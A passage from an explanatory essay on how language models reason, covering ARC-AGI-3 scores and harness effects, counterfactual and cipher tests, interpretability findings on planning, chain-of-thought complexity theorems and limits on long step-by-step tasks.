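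*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, states that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but this doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The human baseline, h, seems to have become more lenient. At launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median among players who completed the level. But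 even doubling h would at most quadruple a score, which is far too little to explain a rise from below 1% to 62.7%.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize also published a second score for Astra on the same games, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness shows the model each new grid and passes on its chosen action. It also determines how much of the model's earlier text stays in the context window for the next turn.

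In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, OpenAI pointed out that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, this time letting the model keep its reasoning and replacing the record with a summary when it grew too long (known as compaction). Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens.

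ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
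| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to Astra's score in the Provider Adapter, which was 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at maximum. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than its best score in the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

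The weights were the same throughout, so the gap comes from the text Astra still had in its context at each turn, not from anything it had learned in training. If a model works out that a certain click rotates a lever and the text containing that conclusion is later removed, the model must work this out again unless it saved the conclusion in its notes. The Standard harness therefore also tests how well a model predicts what it will need later. Astra's notes were good, with a compact shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, but they evidently left out important information.

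It is less clear which part of the adapter helped most. The score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, when there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the long record may explain much of that rise. ARC Prize doesn't give scores with only one of the two features switched on, and it can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

Whether such help is fair depends on what the harness supplies. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness that contained human strategies, and scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter gives Astra back its own earlier work and has no information about the games. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts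 general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize still thinks that a future system with general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness. But human players remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect a test with the adapter seems closer to how people play.

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. The model is still much more expensive than a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers earned roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

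### How far the skill carries over

The format of the games was public, although the games in the scored set were not. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 came out and could have trained it on similar puzzles, but there is no proof that it did. ARC Prize attributes the model's gains to stronger logical reasoning.

Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, somewhat support the more sceptical reading. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which suggests it recognised the type of game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

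Astra also appeared after the format became public, so the same doubt applies to its scores. Even if it was familiar with the genre, it still had to find the rules of each game by playing. But rules are unusually easy to find in these games, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every level has a fixed goal.

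## How can reasoning be told apart from pattern completion?

A model that has seen many similar puzzles in training could get a new one right by reasoning or by completing a pattern. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as working out the answer through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Completing a pattern means continuing the text the way similar texts continued in the training data.

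Reasoning and pattern completion should produce different errors. If a model reasons, its accuracy should depend on how many steps a problem has and how hard they are, and changing an intermediate conclusion should change the answer to match. If it completes patterns, its accuracy should depend on how common similar questions and answers were in training, even when the difficulty stays the same. Common problems tend to be easy, so a good test has to vary how common the problems are while holding their difficulty fixed, or the reverse.

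A model can reason and complete a pattern at the same time, because a pattern can itself be a procedure. Children learn column addition as a pattern: add the digits, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest. A child who follows it can add two numbers that nobody has added before. The distinction depends on how widely the learned pattern applies. A pattern that covers only "36 + 59 = 95" is recall, but one that works for numbers of any length, in any number base, is close to what most people mean by knowing how to add.

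### Does next-token training rule out reasoning?

A common argument says that it does:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. A system that gets rewards only for this can learn only which words tend to follow which.
3. So a language model can't reason.

The first premise is out of date for reasoning models, which also go through reinforcement learning. The second is weaker still, because training determines which outputs are rewarded but not how the network produces them. The best way to predict what follows "36 + 59 =", for every possible pair of numbers, is to add them. The small network that discovered modular addition was trained only to predict answers, and it found an exact method. Training on prediction therefore doesn't prevent reasoning, though it doesn't guarantee it either, since the network that predicted planetary orbits did so without learning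 gravity.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, defend the more modest claim that next-word prediction leaves traces in everything a model does. They compare these traces to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Back pain doesn't show that people can't walk. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

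### Does failure on a trivial variant rule out reasoning?

Another argument starts from results like those on the sibling problem:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It fails on a variant that needs the same reasoning.
3. A system that had reasoned its way to the original answer would solve the variant too.
4. So the model wasn't reasoning on the original.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a test in which Jiang and colleagues (2024) changed the names and quantifiers in logic problems but kept the logic the same. The models' accuracy shifted in predictable ways, which Jiang and colleagues took as a sign that the models were relying on superficial patterns rather than reasoning.

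The second premise needs checking every time, since a variant that looks trivial may be harder, or the model may have misunderstood the new instructions. The third premise fails for people. Suppose an adult has to add 27 and 35 in base nine, which carries at nine instead of ten. The answer is 63, but many people would probably write 62 because they are used to carrying at ten. By this argument, the slip would show that they had never been able to add. A better explanation is that they have a sound method with the number ten built into it, or that they know how to change the method and forgot to.

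Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they actually do on a given occasion). They suggest that people have the competence to handle unfamiliar rules but may need extra time to show it. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't test any people.

The argument does support the weaker conclusion that whatever the model did on the original problem didn't carry over reliably to the variant. The case that the model isn't reasoning gets stronger if the failures persist when it has more time and help, and if they depend on how rare a variant is rather than how hard it is.

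### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu and colleagues looked for such a pattern by changing a rule in each of 11 tasks. Models had to add in other number bases, run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers checked whether the model had understood the new rule by asking a separate, much simpler question, such as which number comes after a given one in base nine.

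GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did consistently worse under the changed rules, and accuracy on addition problems sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain most of its drop in performance.

The most telling result is that every model added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these appear much more often in text. Difficulty seems an unlikely explanation, because bases 9 and 11 are closer to base ten and there is no obvious reason for base 9 to be harder than base 8. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between its accuracy in other bases and in base ten, but did not close it.

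The models still scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that did better on an original task usually did better on its variant too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also concede that some variants may be harder than the originals. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

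More recent models handle a single altered fact well but have trouble carrying it through several steps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on data tables whose values contradicted what they had learned in training. When the question required reading one cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did as well as on the true tables, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost only 1.6 percentage points. On more complex questions, Qwen3.5-9B lost about 20 points. Stronger models followed longer chains of steps better, but they too did worse on the altered tables than on the true ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that even models trained by reinforcement learning lost accuracy when the premises contradicted known facts, falling from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

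Models can also give a famous answer to a problem it doesn't fit. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. If the host had opened a door at random and happened to miss the prize, switching would make no difference. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models recommended switching in altered problems where this was wrong. Models that weren't using a chain of thought also did worst on reworded versions of classic puzzles. But some stronger models recognised the original puzzle behind the new wording, so success on the reworded versions doesn't measure reasoning alone.

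Researchers also use "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened. For example, a model might be told that a program with a hidden setting printed 12, and be asked what it would have printed with a different input. The model first has to infer the hidden setting from the 12. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a program, but got fewer than half of the questions right when they also had to infer something hidden from the output. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested newer models on open-ended "what if" questions, and even the top two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. These failures are weak evidence about memorisation, because the questions require an additional kind of inference and are harder.

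### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested their prediction about probability with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, although the two are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. It decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

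GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a probable sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

Bayes' rule helps to explain what such a gap means:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

If a decoder applies the cipher exactly, P(coded text | answer) is zero for every wrong answer, so the answer's prior probability makes no difference. The prior matters only if the decoder is unsure of some letters and fills them in with whatever seems likely. GPT-4 must therefore have decoded inexactly and relied partly on which text was likely. It must also have done some decoding, because a system that guessed from probability alone would almost never get an improbable message right.

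McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when all the words began with the letter i, sorting them into reverse alphabetical order was harder for the model than ordinary sorting.

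A model could also need more effort for one task than another even when its accuracy is about the same on both. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word (100% and 99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. A person would also be slower at the less familiar task, so this seems compatible with reasoning. A current model might decode all of these ciphers perfectly, in which case its token counts would be more informative than its score.

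### Tracing an answer to its training data

If a model recalls its answers, documents containing those answers should have had a large effect on what it writes. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect of a document x with an influence function:

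influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

f is the log-probability of the model's response, and ∇f measures how f changes with the weights. L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document x, and H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. The formula estimates how much a little extra training on x would raise or lower the probability of the response.

The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often demonstrated a method, in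 a formula or in code, and a document that influenced the answer to one question usually had a similar influence on answers to the same type of question with different numbers.

This is good evidence against the idea that models look up the answers to simple sums. It also fits the view that models can learn procedures from text. But Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, and looked only at transfer within each type. The models may have learned a separate narrow method for each type. Experiments that control the training data point the same way. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that initial training on data generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improved depended on the type of data.

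### Small models outside their training data

Nobody outside the companies that build large commercial models knows exactly what those models were trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data made of letter strings. One basic operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row, writing out the intermediate string.

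The models got 100% right on combinations of operations they had seen in training, but 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations. For example, moving every letter 13 places twice goes once round the alphabet and returns the original string. Models that hadn't trained on this combination wrote the reasoning correctly and then gave a wrong answer. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

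Zhao and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. They support this with a mathematical bound. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it says:

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2BΔ

B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test data on a scale from 0 to 1. But the bound limits the error only when the two are similar. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which the error can never exceed anyway. Test data containing only new combinations has a Δ of 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error in the cases where the models failed.

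The experiments are more persuasive, though they are mostly evidence about narrow training. Training a model only on four-letter strings does little to make it learn a method that works for five. Large language models train on problems of many kinds and lengths, which might teach them more general methods. However, Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they further trained two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. They also found that adding a tiny share of examples of the new combination (0.015%) was enough for a model to learn it quickly, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

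### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the model for the intermediate steps themselves. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how the features affect each other, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

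When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could infer that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes. To test the second, they suppressed the model's Texas features and activated the ones for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link to Austin can't explain this answer. Each step may be simple recall, but the model used the result of one as the input to the next within a single forward pass, before it wrote anything.

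The other well-known example is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. The planned word also influenced the words before it, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

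Their study of addition shows how a memorised pattern can become part of a procedure. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the total roughly, while a separate route uses a small memorised table of sums to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in some academic citations, where nobody has asked for a sum but the model predicts a journal's year of publication from its volume number and the year it began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

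These examples were chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems.

Work on other models suggests that this kind of planning depends partly on size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, which changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity, and found that the information appears at the line break as models get larger. A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the experiments that change the features are stronger evidence.

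Results for small models conflict. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning across 23 models, starting at 1 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found none in small models across 8,640 lines of verse. Changing features at the line break did not affect the rhyme, but making the same changes at the rhyming word did, so these models seem to choose the rhyme only when they write it. Rhyme may be an unusually easy case to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for equally distinct features in code and cooking and found none, though the models might still plan there in some less visible way.

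### What the sceptics dispute

Marcus notes in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* that he has called reasoning a core problem for deep learning since 2012. He cites the survey of reasoning failures by Song and colleagues as evidence that it remains one, even in models sold as reasoning systems. The breadth of those failures is fair evidence against the claim that the problem is solved. But a list of failures doesn't show how often models fail. Concluding from it that they don't reason at all would repeat the mistake in the argument about trivial variants.

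Marcus names Subbarao Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell as fellow sceptics, though their doubts are more specific. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2024) studied whether models that write out their steps can solve planning problems. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the models failed to generalise, which suggested that they lacked true algorithmic reasoning. A model may still have learned a procedure, but it is unclear how widely that procedure applies.

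Mitchell questions what a benchmark score can establish. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), her group gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of grid puzzles, checked their answers, and judged by hand the rules they stated. A score based only on answers can overstate a model's understanding if the model gets the right grid from an accidental regularity in the examples, or understate it if the model finds the right rule but fills in a cell wrongly. The stated rule is imperfect evidence too, since a model may not have used the rule it gives.

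Lindsey and colleagues describe the Dallas example as genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Most of the sceptics' evidence is compatible with that, because a model with both routes could succeed on a familiar question and fail on an altered one. The remaining dispute is over how general the internal steps are. One way to investigate this would be to trace both calculations in a model that adds well in base ten and badly in base nine. If the model uses the same addition features in both but still carries at ten in base nine, it has a general method and is wrong only about when to carry. If those features play no part in its base-nine answers, the method it learned is specific to base ten.

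## Why does writing out intermediate steps help?

A model doesn't have to write down every step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it got from Dallas to Texas to Austin within a single forward pass. But each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps the model can compute before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result allows further steps, because the next pass takes that result as input and can use all the layers again.

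### Five cups and thirty swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes thirty swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. Where the cups end up depends on the order of the swaps as well as which swaps were made. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE.

If a model writes down the row after every swap, each step is easy because it depends only on the last row written and the next swap. To answer immediately, the model would have to account for all thirty swaps in one pass.

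A long sum differs from the cup problem because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. To add up a thousand numbers that are each a one or a two, you can count the twos and add a thousand. A transformer can do this counting in parallel, because attention can average over all the tokens in a single layer, and multiplying the average by the length of the list gives the total. Counting the swaps wouldn't be enough to work out the final order of the cups, because that depends on the order in which the swaps happen.

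The swaps do allow a shortcut, which is to merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge those in pairs, and so on. This reduces 30 swaps to 15 rearrangements, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds instead of 30 steps. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

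### What the theorems say

Two sets of theorems make this argument precise. Both concern what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do as its input length, n, increases.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare transformers with Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They show that a transformer can reproduce any Turing machine's calculation if it may write one token for each of the machine's steps. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) intermediate tokens. Then

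TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and SPACE is the equivalent for the amount of tape it uses. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A second upper limit is that a Turing machine can do the transformer's work in about n² + t(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

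The results depend on how many tokens the transformer may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little. With about n tokens, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. The row of cups is an automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which computer scientists usually consider feasible for an ordinary computer.

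Both upper limits assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The lower limit also needs an idealised form of attention that spreads its weight equally over some tokens and ignores the rest. It further assumes that a token can't attend to itself and that each layer can rescale a chosen part of its input, which is a small change to the standard design.

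Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use Boolean circuits instead, which are networks of simple logic gates. If a circuit with T(n) gates can solve a problem, a transformer can solve it with about T(n) written tokens:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

Here T(n) can be any polynomial, the network's internal vectors grow with log n, and the 1 means numerical precision stays constant. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, which the network looks up in later passes. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, so it doesn't show that one network can work for every length.

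They also prove a result about deciding whether n rearrangements return five objects, such as the cups, to their original order. A transformer can do this with about n intermediate tokens. Without any, it can't do it for every n, even if its vectors grow polynomially with n and its precision grows with log n. The impossibility result assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed number of layers, but each gate can take any number of inputs. NC¹ circuits have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with log n.

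According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. Transformers with a chain of thought of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine.

### What a network can do and what it learns

None of this rules out doing thirty swaps in a single pass. The theorems imply that a model with a fixed number of layers must eventually fail as the list gets longer, but they don't give the length at which it starts to fail. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, which might be plenty for five rounds of merging.

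The theorems also don't show that a model will use its written steps well. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper limits apply to anything a transformer can learn, but their lower limits only show that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, as with the small networks that failed at multiplication even though the same kind of network could do it after different training.

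Li and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. Networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well.

Written steps also give a network more information during training, which might explain the difference. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the intermediate orders but didn't let them read those orders back, and these networks still failed. The same training worked well for modular addition on a clock with seven positions, up to a reasonable length, even in networks with few layers. So for rearrangements, the benefit comes from reusing stored results, as the theory predicts.

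### Replacing the steps with dots

A model that writes a row of dots before its answer gets extra computation without writing any meaningful steps. Each dot passes through all the layers, and the answer can draw on whatever the network computes there. But a dot doesn't record an intermediate result, such as the order of the cups, for the next pass to read, so the chain of dependent operations doesn't get longer. Dots should therefore help with work that a network can do in parallel.

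In an early experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), mentioned by Li and colleagues, a model that wrote only dots, as many as the tokens a problem needed, did no better than when it answered directly. Even networks trained on dots may not use them. In one experiment in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of dots and chains of thought adapted to each problem. With dots, the networks stayed at baseline accuracy on problems of length 12 and 14. One network scored above 95% at length 10, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was barely using them.

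Larger models do benefit somewhat from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions that require an intermediate value. On a task that involves two lookups and the position of a letter, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On a task that requires adding two numerical facts, fifty dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%, while fifty counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. That makes sense, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the computation at a dot before the question can't use the question.

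These gains show that a model can do useful computation that doesn't appear in its text. But the gains are small, so extra computation alone probably explains little of the benefit of a real chain of thought on problems with many dependent steps.

### Is there a ceiling at twenty or thirty steps?

In theory, a model that writes down every step could track the cups indefinitely. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that in practice the design of transformers imposes a much lower limit on tasks like this.

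Their main test uses rows of 8, 12 or 16 objects. The model receives a starting order and a target order, and has to turn the first into the second by swapping neighbours. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. Unlike in the cups puzzle, the model has to choose the swaps. This is easy, because repeatedly swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always works.

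Twelve models took the test, and their accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. Guo and colleagues call this depth the deterministic horizon. On problems deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% with a chain of thought and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that solves the puzzle. GPT-4o's results show how accuracy fell with depth:

| Depth of problem | Chain of thought | With the solver |
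|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

A horizon isn't in itself a sign of a ceiling. Anyone who makes a mistake on 2% of steps will get through 35 steps without one only about half the time. Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the error rate rises along the chain:

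error at step d = ε₀ + γ′d

P(no error in d steps) ≤ exp(−ε₀d − γ′d²/2)

The estimates for GPT-4o are 0.02 for ε₀ and 0.001 for γ′, which give a horizon of about 22 steps. If training removed the constant error ε₀ but did not change γ′, the horizon would rise only to about 37 steps. If training could also lower γ′, there would be no ceiling near this depth. The argument therefore depends on whether the architecture fixes γ′.

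The evidence for that is weak. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how much information attention can carry, under several modelling assumptions, but the limit is far too high to matter here. With rough guesses about GPT-4o's design, it allows 2^18,425 distinguishable states, while sixteen objects have only about 2^44 possible orders. They suggest instead that attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows, so less of the relevant information gets through at each step. They did find attention spreading in five open models, but they estimate that this explains only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the important tokens, which they didn't measure separately. They also say that formally linking the capacity limit to the error rate remains an open problem.

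Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions. Its accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points at depths up to ten, but by only 0.9 points beyond depth 20. They take this as support for a limit imposed by the architecture. However, they trained only one small model on a modest amount of data, and they acknowledge that larger experiments are needed to tell whether the cause is limited capacity or too little data.

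Another argument, based on four open models, is that wider networks have longer horizons. The two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had horizons of 19 and 20, and the two with about 70 billion both had 28. Even if these figures are right, the larger models differ in more than width, and Guo and colleagues note that total size explains the pattern at least as well.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. GPT-4o has a horizon of 22 and solved 28.3% of the problems deeper than 20, while Llama-3.3-70B has a horizon of 28 but solved only 24.6% of them. If Llama's errors followed a curve of the form above and crossed 50% at depth 28, it would have solved roughly 40% of these problems, given the study's mix of depths. Either its accuracy falls much more steeply than that curve allows, or its horizon is closer to 20. If the horizon is wrong, much of the apparent effect of width disappears.

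The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The newest was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The reasoning models ran at medium or default effort, so Guo and colleagues treat their horizons as lower bounds. o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31, ahead of the larger o3 at 29. They attribute this to how o3-mini reasons, which suggests that training can change the horizon.

A limit on the length of visible answers probably had little effect, since that limit or a timeout cut off only 12 of 2,880 sampled failures. Deeper problems also tended to have longer rows, which could make each step harder. However, GPT-4o had a similar horizon (21) when it simulated automata, where the number of states doesn't have to grow with depth.

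The study is good evidence that these models became unreliable after a few dozen exact steps, but it doesn't show that transformers must. A more direct test would give a model a correct record of five, fifty or five hundred swaps and ask only for the next row. If errors became more common as the correct record grew, even after much more training, the case for an inherent limit would be far stronger. The study also attributes the failures to extended reasoning, but it compared harder problems with easier ones, not longer and shorter thinking about the same problem. Encouraging the models to think for longer changed their accuracy by only about one point.

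### Handing exact steps to a program

The gap between 17–42% and 76–94% is weak evidence about why the models failed, because the program searched for the complete solution and a model only had to call it correctly and copy out the result. The remaining errors came from formatting, parsing and copying. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on what a tool can add. They didn't test tools that make mistakes.

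Using a program would make sense even if a model's architecture didn't limit how many steps it could track, because small error rates add up. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has about an even chance of completing 700 steps without a mistake, while a program can carry out millions of swaps without error. For the cups, the program needs only a few lines of code to read each swap and update the row. A model could write that code itself. It might make a mistake, but someone can test the code on a few swaps before running it on thousands.

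Whether the solver is worth using depends on how serious an error would be. On problems of depth ten or less, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about seven percentage points, which may not matter for a casual question. But if a user needs 95% reliability, the fitted error model implies that GPT-4o can manage only 2.4 steps. That estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a curve fitted to much lower success rates. Still, Guo and colleagues reasonably recommend using a tool to check exact calculations at almost any depth when safety depends on them.

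The approach is harder to apply when the problem isn't already in a form that a program can use. Guo and colleagues report similar gains on software faults from real projects, where Claude Opus 4.5 went from 29.6% to 91.2%. But they selected faults in programs that behave the same way on every run and for which a correct trace was available. In ordinary work, the model would first have to decide which part of a task is exact and describe it correctly to the program. If the description were wrong, even a perfect solver couldn't correct for it.

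## What does training a model to reason change?

In 2022, researchers got language models to write out reasoning steps by changing the prompt, without changing the weights. Wei and colleagues included a few worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step". According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), such prompts substantially improved performance on complex tasks.

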